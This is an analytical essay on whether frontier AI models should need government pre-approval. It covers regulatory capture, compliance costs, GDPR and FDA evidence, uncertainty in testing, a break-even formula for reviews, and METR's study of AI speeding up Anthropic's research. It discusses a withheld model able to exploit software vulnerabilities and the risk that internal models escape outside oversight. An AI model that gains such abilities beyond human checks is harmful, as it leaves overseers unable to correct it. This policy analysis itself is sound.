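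The third source is Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the White House's Council on Wage and Price Stability. He had expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. He concluded that companies often want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses". His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong, which gives politicians a respectable reason for the law. Bootleggers also support it, because they can sell illegal liquor while the legal sellers are closed.

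Yandle's example explains how a bad law can gather support, but it doesn't show that any particular law is bad. Closing bars on Sundays might both reduce drunkenness and enrich bootleggers. When a company campaigns for a rule that would profit it, it makes sense to read the rule's details closely, because the company's advantage is likely to be there.

### The accusation against AI companies

Marc Andreessen used Yandle's story in his June 2023 essay on AI and expanded on it in a podcast the following month. He said big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in which nobody could enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). He said their lobbying also targeted open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He compared the situation to the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008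 financial crisis. In his view, the banks' lawyers and lobbyists largely wrote that law, and the biggest banks stayed as powerful as before. A spokesperson for his firm declined to say which AI companies he meant.

Most listeners would have thought of OpenAI. Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two months earlier, and within days the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity had published *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*. The group argued that Altman could easily support licensing because OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars in backing. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned the accusation into a political program. They wrote that companies begin as startups, fight their way to a dominant position and then try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" through regulation. Their firm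 would support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who didn't, regardless of their other views.

The accusation that regulation protects established companies was still common in 2026. In June, Nick Gillespie of the libertarian magazine Reason revived a 2018 remark by Mark Zuckerberg, made when Congress was considering rules for social media. Zuckerberg said that a company as large as Facebook "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules, and that a new company might find this harder. In September, Bolt (2026) made the accusation in a headline, *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*. Zuckerberg's remark is good evidence that Facebook knew regulation could burden smaller rivals more. It doesn't show that he supported regulation for that reason, and he was facing congressional hearings at the time.

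### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

If complying with an AI law cost $2 million a year for safety staff, lawyers and an outside auditor, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.4 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $5 million would spend 40 percent. That would probably close the smaller company unless investors covered the bill. If the cost were instead 0.4 percent of revenue for everyone, the smaller company would pay $20,000 and be at no disadvantage. The damage to competition therefore depends on how much of the cost is fixed.

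The $2 million figure is an illustration, but official estimates exist for the European Union's AI Act, whose main requirements cover uses such as software that screens job applicants. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. This setup cost matters most for competition, because a company needs the system before it can sell its first product. The cost equals 4 to 7 percent of one year's revenue for a company that takes in €5 million, and less than 0.1 percent for one that takes in €500 million. These figures are forecasts and exclude the tests for biological or cyber dangers that a frontier developer would run, but they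 support the premise that a substantial part of the cost is fixed.

Most of the American proposals would spare small companies most or all of this cost. California's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act also places lighter requirements on small developers. A startup with $5 million in revenue would pay little or nothing under such a law. For the companies that pay in full, $2 million is at most 0.4 percent of revenue.

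Americans for Prosperity also objected to exemptions, arguing that a promising startup might stay small to avoid the costs that come with growth. This happens in France, which has an unusually large number of companies with 49 employees because several labor rules begin at 50. But companies do this when crossing the threshold costs a lot compared with the gain from growing. A company approaching $500 million in revenue would have little reason to turn away customers to save $2 million.

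Exemptions for small companies also fit Stigler's theory. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, because legislators consider the number of firms and voters as well as sales. When the US government gave out valuable quotas for importing oil, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Startups and their investors also lobby, so political influence over AI rules may not always favor the biggest companies.

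Comparing compliance costs with training costs weakens the argument further. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. If a run costs $400 million, a $2 million compliance bill adds half of one percent. An investor willing to pay for the run is unlikely to refuse that addition, so the price of computing power, rather than the cost of compliance, keeps most startups from training frontier models.

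Licensing also makes companies wait. Suppose a startup spends $10 million a month and has enough cash for nine months. If it has to wait three months for a license, it spends $30 million, a third of its cash, before it can sell anything. Larkfield, the established company in the earlier example, can keep selling last year's model while it waits for permission to release the new one. The startup's $30 million is fifteen times the $2 million compliance bill, and an exemption from auditing would not remove the delay. A company that has dealt with the agency before may also know what its officials want to see, and can afford to hire its former staff. A disclosure law favors established companies much less because nobody has to wait for an answer. The capture argument is therefore considerably stronger against a licensing agency than against most of the bills before Congress in 2026.

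### Evidence from licensed occupations

Economists have studied occupational licensing for decades because neighboring states often treat the same job differently. An early paper, Simon Rottenberg's *Economics of Occupational Licensing* (1962), looked at Illinois, where license holders included 14,500 barbers and 45,500 beauticians. Rottenberg judged from informal evidence that officials ran the licensing laws to raise the incomes of people already in the trades. Complaints about unlicensed practitioners did not come from consumers.

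In a 2019 study, Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared workers on either side of state borders and estimated that licensing an occupation reduces the number of people working in it by 17 to 27 percent on average. In 2023, Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing reduced the combined value to workers and customers by about 12 percent, even after accounting for improvements in the quality of work.

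These studies are strong evidence that licenses keep people out of an occupation. They are weaker evidence about whether the most important licenses are worth having, because they compare states that license a job with states that don't. Every state licenses surgeons, so the comparison leaves them out, and it draws most heavily on jobs where the case for a license is weak enough that some legislatures rejected it. The harm from a bad haircut also falls on the customer, who can go elsewhere next time.

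### Evidence from GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer comparison because it imposed new duties on technology companies of every size. It gave people rights over the data companies hold about them and required companies to protect that data. The EU adopted it in 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019, recording each quarter which apps were available and how many people had installed them. When enforcement of the GDPR began, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2 percent. The apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them did little harm, but the drop in new apps mattered more. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European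 Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, the higher cost would have discouraged only the hopeless ones.

The researchers then built a model of the app market and estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps, before counting any gain in privacy. In their 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app that was already finished.

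The study's main weakness is that it had no group of unaffected apps for comparison. GDPR covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever the company is based, so the researchers had to compare the market before and after the law. New apps also became scarcer on Apple's store, so a change in Google's policies can't explain the decline, though a worldwide slowdown as the app market matured still could. The decline began before enforcement, when developers may have been preparing for the law or something else may have been discouraging them.

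*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in venture investment in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. After the EU began enforcing its privacy regulation, the monthly number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent relative to deals in American companies, and the amounts invested fell by 13.2 percent. Deals by European investors fell by 13.0 percent, but that drop was not statistically significant. The effects were larger for new companies and those that relied on data. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor, which made up for part of the loss.

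An earlier paper by three of the same economists, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), found that European ventures also lost investment relative to those in the rest of the world, mostly after enforcement began and only slightly after the law was adopted. That timing makes GDPR a more convincing cause than a general European decline. The size of the effect is harder to estimate, because if investors responded to GDPR by moving money from Berlin to Boston, the method would count both the fall in Berlin and the rise in Boston and overstate Europe's loss.

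These studies show fewer newcomers, but the capture argument also requires established companies to gain market share. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tested this by tracking the outside suppliers that websites use for advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after enforcement began, websites used about 15 percent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small ones, and the market became about 17 percent more concentrated. However, Janßen and colleagues note that the drop in suppliers was temporary.

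### What carries over to frontier AI

GDPR applied to a student with one app as well as to Google, so the disappearance of a million little-used apps is almost no evidence about the effects of a law that covers perhaps a dozen companies. GDPR also made personal data less profitable. In the German survey, 38 percent of the developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. Some developers may have given up because they could no longer earn enough, however cheap the paperwork was. Requiring a frontier developer to test for biological dangers doesn't take away its usual way of making money.

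The effect of uncertainty under GDPR is more likely to carry over to AI regulation. Jia and colleagues explain that nobody knew exactly what GDPR required until courts had interpreted it. Many small companies planned to copy the large platforms they depended on, but some of those platforms announced their own plans only around the day enforcement began. An AI law that requires "adequate" precautions could create similar uncertainty for investors, who might avoid a startup that is about to cross the law's threshold. A startup built on another company's frontier model might also suffer when an agency delays or suspends that model.

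Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, objects even to rules that exempt almost every company. In a 2025 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, he said his firm most feared a law that applied to only five, ten or fifteen companies. He argued that passing such a law means accepting a concentrated market and helps to create one. He wants a founder with ten engineers to be able to try to build a frontier model.

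The costs don't support the second half of this argument. If a company is exempt until it has $500 million in revenue, the exemption can hardly be the reason it never earns that much, and ten engineers without the money for a huge training run can't reach the frontier under any law. Perault might still be right about the politics. Officials who regularly meet the same ten companies may start to see them as the whole industry and later write broader rules with those companies in mind. His argument would also be stronger if training became cheap enough for a small team to build a dangerous model, because legislators would then have a reason to remove the exemption.

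The interview also covered a more specific danger, posed by California's SB 813. The bill, which lawmakers were considering that year, would have protected AI companies from some lawsuits if they voluntarily met certain safety standards. If only the largest companies could afford to meet the standards, only they would have had the protection, and cautious customers might then have preferred them to startups without it. Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, supports more safety regulation than Perault does, but he thought this objection deserved an answer. A mandatory scheme that exempts small companies does not favor large ones in this way.

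### When companies want weaker rules

If licensing protects established companies, one would expect them to ask for it. OpenAI did in 2023, although its proposed capability threshold would have exempted most startups. By 2025 its CEO, Sam Altman, had turned against the idea. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to California's SB 1047 in 2024. That bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its burden fell on companies like them.

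Each company may well want whatever rules suit it at the moment. If so, the theory no longer predicts that companies will seek strict rules, and their support for a bill can't count as proof that the bill is a trick. Economists have had this difficulty with Stigler's theory in general. ProMarket (2021) noted that industries have opposed new regulations too often to ignore, and that the theory does poorly at explaining why regulation begins or ends.

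People who study AI policy tend to fear the opposite kind of capture, in which companies weaken or block regulation. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for a study published in 2024. The experts worried mainly that AI companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others, rather than to rules that shut out startups. The channels of influence they named most often were agenda-setting (15 of the 17 interviews), which means influencing which problems officials consider, and direct advocacy (13). These are the opinions of a small group, and they don't establish how often the influence worked.

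Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 is a recent test, because a leading company did write the rules. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, so it would have done little to keep out rivals. Hashim found more signs of an industry protecting itself from regulators. If the government asked a judge to block a model, the judge would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later, and the states would lose most of their power to do so.

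Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave a more innocent account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things it would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulating a bill is showing what it would settle for. Anthropic's quarrel with the executive branch is also a possible motive, unrelated to competitors. But a company can write rules that suit it without having a bad motive. The episode supports the claim that established companies help write the rules, but it counts against the prediction that they will use the opportunity to make the rules strict.

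The draft also illustrates how capture could happen among auditors. Stanciuc reported that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would limit that competition by licensing auditors. But a government office would then decide who may become an auditor, and the first licensed auditors, like Friedman's barbers, would have a reason to want a harder test for everyone else.

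## What a regulator can know before a model is released

An auditor or licensing agency can do its job only if someone can determine a model's capabilities before its release. Many opponents of licensing think nobody can find out enough by then. This objection would apply even if the agency's staff were honest and lobbying had no influence on them.

### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

The general form of the objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central authority could not direct an economy as well as many separate buyers and sellers do. His reason was that much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which people hold in small pieces and can't pass to a central office as statistics. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers.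 Prices allow such people to coordinate without an overseer. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek's argument applies well to the benefits of an AI model. A court interpreter or a dairy farmer might find a use for Larkfield's model that neither Larkfield nor any official would think of in March. An agency that had to weigh benefits against dangers could test for some of the dangers but would know little about the benefits.

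The argument applies less well to a model's dangers. Whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen is a scientific question, and Hayek granted that for scientific knowledge "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position". He added that somebody still has to choose the experts. Government officials also know things that developers don't, which is why Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who opposes pre-approval, supports voluntary government testing. He said in a news report, republished by the advocacy group Encode, that companies may not know what the government knows about foreign adversaries or about its own systems.

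Prices don't supply the missing knowledge about danger either. The price of tin reflects its scarcity because the people who use tin pay for it. When an extortion gang buys access to Larkfield's model, Larkfield can't learn anything from the price about the hospital patients the gang will harm.

### Risk, uncertainty and false comfort

Scholars at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) have developed an AI-specific version of the argument. It starts from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein (2024) describes such uncertainty as a situation in which people can imagine the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. A fire insurer can estimate risk from its records of many houses, but there are no comparable records of disasters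 caused by frontier models.

In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) points out that regulators always know less than the companies they oversee. She thinks AI makes this worse because developers are still learning what their own models can do. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) says that managing a harm requires defining it, detecting it and designing an instrument against it that produces few misses and few false alarms. With a general-purpose model, the first step, defining the harm, fails because people will use the model in ways that nobody has listed.

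Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that drug approval is the wrong precedent for vetting AI models. A drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, he writes, while a language model's behavior depends on an almost unlimited range of inputs. Even developers with full access to their models can't stop them from making things up. Lyons therefore concludes that a government certificate would give "at most a false sense of security", and Chilson uses nearly the same words.

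Lyons is right that nobody can guarantee how a model will respond to every input, but it is easier to test whether a model has a particular dangerous ability. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, the testers know it can do so, even if it doesn't do so every time. If it fails, they learn much less, because they may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Testing can therefore show that a model is dangerous far more convincingly than it can show that a model is safe. That is a good reason to distrust safety certificates and to doubt a licensing law that makes Larkfield prove its model safe enough, but a weaker reason to oppose emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act, which an official can issue only after finding a danger.

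Uncertainty also makes it harder to defend a release. If nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, Larkfield can't assure the public that the chance is small. AEI's 2024 article accepts this and says governments should prevent a release when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. It leaves open who should judge when that point has been reached.

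Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI. She would rather prepare for the consequences, and argues that insurance may deal with them better than risk management. But an insurer can't set a premium without estimating how often claims will arise and how large they will be, and Howell distrusts risk management because such estimates don't exist. Insurance also pays only after the damage, and no insurer has enough money to cover a pandemic.

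### The comparison with drug approval

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that an executive order might require developers to prove new models safe "just like an FDA drug". Free-market writers answered that the FDA's record was the best argument against the idea. Most of their answers drew on Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 law that made drug companies prove that their products work.

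*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) reports that Peltzman used trends in the drug market to estimate that companies would have introduced 41 new drugs a year without the law. With the law they introduced 16, about 60 percent fewer. The number also fell by 54 percent relative to Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked. If scientists everywhere had run out of easy discoveries, Britain should have seen a similar decline.

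Peltzman used evaluations by the American Medical Association to check whether the missing drugs were useless, as a supporter of the law might argue. Drugs that the association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after 1962 than before, and new drugs as a group didn't hold their sales any better once the FDA was certifying them. He concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

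Later critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, so the law can't be responsible for the whole decline. Peltzman's test of effectiveness is also open to doubt, because it relies partly on which drugs people kept buying. A 1977 essay, *Politics of Policy Analysis*, observed that patients, unlike ordinary consumers, can't evaluate a drug themselves and must leave the choice to somebody else. Doctors can be wrong about a drug for years. An early notice of Peltzman's study in the magazine Reason predicted that the FDA would attack it on this point.

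The more important limit for AI is that Peltzman estimated the cost of adding stricter procedures and a requirement to prove effectiveness. American drug companies had already needed to submit evidence of safety since 1938. No serious proposal would make Larkfield prove that its model is useful. Peltzman did believe that losses from unsafe drugs before 1962 were also "trivial compared to their gains from innovation", but drug companies already had to go through a safety review then.

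The disaster that led to the 1962 law is a better test of what reviewers can find out. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Few American children were affected, because FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence until doctors abroad discovered the harm. The Cato Institute (2024) argued in its magazine *Regulation* that the FDA might well have approved the drug eventually, and quoted two drug researchers who thought even the tests required after 1962 would not have revealed the danger.

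If they are right, the delay, not the tests, protected Americans. That supports the opponents' claim that officials can't foresee harm, but it also shows that waiting can be valuable when nobody knows what to test for. The waiting worked only because Europeans were taking the drug, and nobody would have learned of the harm if every country had waited.

Opponents also complain that approval is slow. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance noted that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although the number in testing had grown from about 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000. He blamed "fearful" regulators for ordering unnecessary tests to protect themselves if something goes wrong. His figures don't show how many of the additional drugs deserved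 approval. Mulligan has stronger evidence from generic drugs, which contain ingredients that doctors have used for years. A 1984 law required the FDA to decide on each application within 180 days, but by 2015 the median wait was 42 months.

A deadline in an AI licensing law might fail in the same way. But approval doesn't always have to be so slow. Mulligan also cites research on a 1992 reform that gave the FDA money from company fees and set targets for its reviews of new drugs. The research found that patients gained substantially, with little loss of safety.

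### Marginal risk and Mythos

Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, thinks governments should not create new rules for AI until somebody has shown what danger AI adds. In *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024), a commentary for Fortune, he calls this added danger marginal risk. He cites past warnings that came to nothing. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, yet companies later released far more powerful models with little effect on security. People also predicted that deepfakes would distort the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado had seen no meaningful example.

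The principle is sensible, because withholding Larkfield's model protects nobody if it gives a student only what a library would. But Casado sets a stricter standard, defining marginal risk as "a new class of risk, introduced by a new technology" that requires a fundamental change in policy. A model that made ordinary bank fraud ten times as common would do great harm without adding a new class of risk.

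The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose that each of ten successive models raises an amateur's chance of carrying out a serious attack by one percentage point. A regulator who compares each model with the one before will find a small marginal risk each time, although together they raise the chance by ten points. Comparing each model with the world before any of them would show the full increase, but it might also lead the regulator to block the tenth model when the ninth is already available to everyone.

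Casado wrote in 2024 that the discussion of marginal risk still consisted of research questions and hypotheticals. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Mythos, to the public for the time being, after its tests showed that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in software used throughout the economy. Castro quotes the company in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* as saying that such models may "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Castro opposes pre-approval but calls the concern legitimate.

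Mythos is evidence of marginal risk, because attackers had no comparable tool before. It also weakens the claim that nobody can discover dangers before release, since Anthropic's staff discovered this one. Lyons instead stresses that Anthropic found the problem and dealt with it without a government order. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could improve their defenses. Lyons expects reputation and commercial interest to lead other developers to behave the same way.

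One company's caution is weak evidence that others will be careful. A developer that is short of money, or whose rival is about to release something similar, has a strong reason to interpret an ambiguous test result in its own favor. A company that handles a danger alone may also leave others unprepared. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that the federal cybersecurity agency should have had early access so it could help utilities and other infrastructure companies prepare. She preferred to give officials an advisory role rather than a veto.

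Juan Londono of Cato thought the government overreacted. He asked in the Washington Examiner whether an administration that responds to every advance in AI with heavier regulation ever had a policy. He wrote that more powerful models will inevitably carry more risk, so an administration that abandons light regulation now will impose even harsher rules when the next models arrive.

Londono is right that hurried rules tend to be bad, but his complaint is hard to combine with Casado's principle that governments should act once they have evidence of marginal risk. Andreessen Horowitz repeated that principle in 2026. Its introduction to a conversation with Casado, *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, called for laws that rest on evidence and clearly define marginal risks. If officials must wait for evidence, and acting after it arrives is panic, they may never act. They could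 avoid acting without evidence or in haste by announcing in advance which test results would lead to which restrictions. Companies would then know what to expect, and a new model would face restrictions only if its test results crossed a threshold that officials had already set.

### A break-even calculation

The earlier test of whether a delay saves lives on balance also works in money, with the reduction in the chance of a disaster split into two factors. A review pays for itself when

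*d* × *c* × *H* > *V* × *t*

where *d* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *c* the chance that the review catches the danger and prevents the harm, *H* the cost of the harm, *V* the value lost in each month of delay and *t* the number of months.

Suppose that one model in a hundred is dangerous, that the review catches half of the dangerous ones, and that a three-month delay costs $1 billion a month. Then one review in 200 prevents a disaster. Each review costs $3 billion, so preventing one disaster costs an average of $600 billion. The reviews are worthwhile only if the average disaster would cost more than that.

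| Case | Chance of danger | Chance of catching it | Cost of delay | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 50% | $3 billion | $600 billion |
| Two-week review | 1% | 50% | $0.5 billion | $100 billion |
| Weak test | 1% | 5% | $3 billion | $6 trillion |
| Danger less common | 0.1% | 50% | $3 billion | $6 trillion |
| Developer would catch four-fifths of the same dangers | 1% | 10% | $3 billion | $3 trillion |
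| Five-year review | 1% | 50% | $60 billion | $12 trillion |

The five-year case comes from Castro, who says safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. The case above it quantifies Lyons's argument. If companies like Anthropic already find most dangers and act on them, a government review helps only with the ones they miss or ignore.

The FRONTIER Act counts $1 billion in property damage as a catastrophe. In the starting case, the chance of preventing a loss of that size is worth only $5 million, so a three-month review of every model would cost far more than it is worth. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If the danger were a pandemic of that size, the same review would be worth $80 billion, nearly 27 times the cost of the delay.

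False alarms make reviews more expensive. If the review wrongly flags one safe model in ten, it will flag about 20 safe models for every dangerous one it catches, because safe models are far more common. If each false alarm delays a release by another six months, the break-even harm in the starting case rises from $600 billion to about $719 billion.

Howell would object that nobody knows *d*, but an official can still calculate how large *d* must be to justify a review. With a $16 trillion harm and a test that works half the time, a three-month review is worth its cost if the chance of danger is above about 1 in 2,700. Judging whether the chance is above that figure is easier than estimating it exactly, though it may still be too hard. The calculation can also be abused, since anyone can justify any delay by assuming a large enough disaster. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School,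 discuss this combination of very uncertain costs and benefits with a possible near-existential risk as a central difficulty in evaluating AI regulation.

The chance that a model is dangerous and the chance that a test catches the danger are facts about AI, so a libertarian and a supporter of big government could look at the same test results and agree on both. Distrust of the state rightly affects the rest of the calculation, because someone who expects officials to be slow and fearful will expect longer delays and more false alarms.

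The chance of catching a danger also depends on who does the testing. CAISI, the federal testing office, announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind before deployment. Companies take part voluntarily, and the office has no regulatory power. Both supporters and opponents of stricter rules want more funding for it, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that Congress should build this expertise early, because a government can't acquire it in days or even months once it faces an emergency. He writes that a vulnerability in Anthropic's Fable model apparently surprised the government in June, and that officials had to improvise a response.

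Better-equipped testers would be useful under nearly any system, including a voluntary one. They also fit the approach Mackenzie Arnold proposed in Berkman Klein Center's *Radical Optionality*. Arnold argues that governments know enough to do something but not enough to regulate today, and warns that fixed rules could soon be out of date. But money can't make an immature test reliable, and a licensing agency that opened before its tests worked would resemble the weak-test case in the table.

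### Correcting harm afterwards

Permissionless innovation depends on the premise that even if tests before release are unreliable, people can release a model, watch what happens and fix what goes wrong. The best defense of this premise is Aaron Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, which compares two ways of dealing with danger. One is anticipation, in which people try to predict dangers and prevent them, and the other is resilience, in which they build up the wealth, knowledge and flexibility to recover from whatever happens. Wildavsky thought that anticipation works when people can predict a danger and know how to stop it. Otherwise, he argued, they will spend money on the wrong precautions and have less left for the emergency that does arrive.

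Trial and error also teaches people how to live with a technology. AEI's example is the British laws that once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of each motor vehicle. AEI argues that the public learned to expect slow vehicles. After Parliament repealed the rule, people on the roads didn't know how fast the vehicles could go and failed to get out of the way in time.

People could learn from road accidents because each one harmed a few people, the cause was obvious, and drivers and pedestrians could change their behavior before the next. Many AI errors are similar. If a model drafts bad contracts, customers will complain and the developer can correct the model within weeks.

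A computer attack is harder to correct, because software companies can repair the weakness but can't recover the data that thieves have copied. Developers also can't recall a model that anyone can download, because they can't delete other people's copies. The worst case is a pathogen that spreads between people. By the time doctors had traced it to a model, withdrawing the model wouldn't help people already infected. Wildavsky's resilience would still help, since a rich country with good laboratories would develop a vaccine sooner. But the argument that people learn from errors holds only if the errors are small enough for people to survive and apply the lessons.

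Kevin Frazier replies that bad rules can be irreversible too. In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025), he warns that an early law may entrench the largest companies and, by preventing some inventions, slow later ones that would have built on them. He adds that laws, "like zombies, are hard to kill", and recommends that they expire unless legislators renew them. His warning is a good reason for expiry dates, but the two kinds of error still aren't equal, because Congress can undo a bad law, even if reluctantly, but not an epidemic.

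Trial and error can also begin on a small scale. Drug companies test a new medicine on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds of patients and then on thousands. Project Glasswing was a similar limited trial, in which a few companies used Mythos to find and repair weaknesses while the public had no access to it. By June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. A government could require such stages only for models with a proven dangerous ability. Most models would then reach customers without delay, though a strict libertarian would still object that the government was deciding when the public could have the others.

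### Dangerous models inside companies

Toner disputes the assumption behind all of this, that the danger begins when a model reaches the public. She says many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use frontier models internally. A barrier to release does nothing about those risks, and it lengthens the time a company has an advanced model that independent experts can't examine.

Her point became more pressing in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably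 improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica doubts how far the evidence applies to messier work, because much of it comes from tasks with clear answers.

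In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates what this implies for individual researchers. She reasons that models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires better methods to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes researchers' work and experiments, and the experiments also need computing power. In a simple model that gives work and experiments equal weight, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work, so a two- to threefold acceleration needs four to nine times as much work. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so she puts the present figure at perhaps ten times, with great uncertainty.

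When AI progress is twice as fast, a three-month review holds back as much progress as a six-month review did before. Customers therefore lose twice the benefits during a review of the same length, but a developer may also reach the next dangerous ability in half the time. The speed-up is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the general pace hadn't changed. The acceleration becomes clear when the data include unreleased models, so an agency that examined models only at release would have missed it.

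METR's work also tests directly whether outsiders can learn anything useful about a frontier developer. In the public version of a document, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

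A few well-informed outsiders thus corrected a developer's public account of itself, which suggests that a regulator could also obtain the relevant knowledge. But they depended on the developer's cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, even in public models.

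A law could give evaluators access to internal models and records without giving anyone power over releases. That would address Toner's objection better than pre-release approval would. But it would also give officials more access to a company's private work than a review at release would, so libertarians who use her argument against licensing may like her alternative even less.

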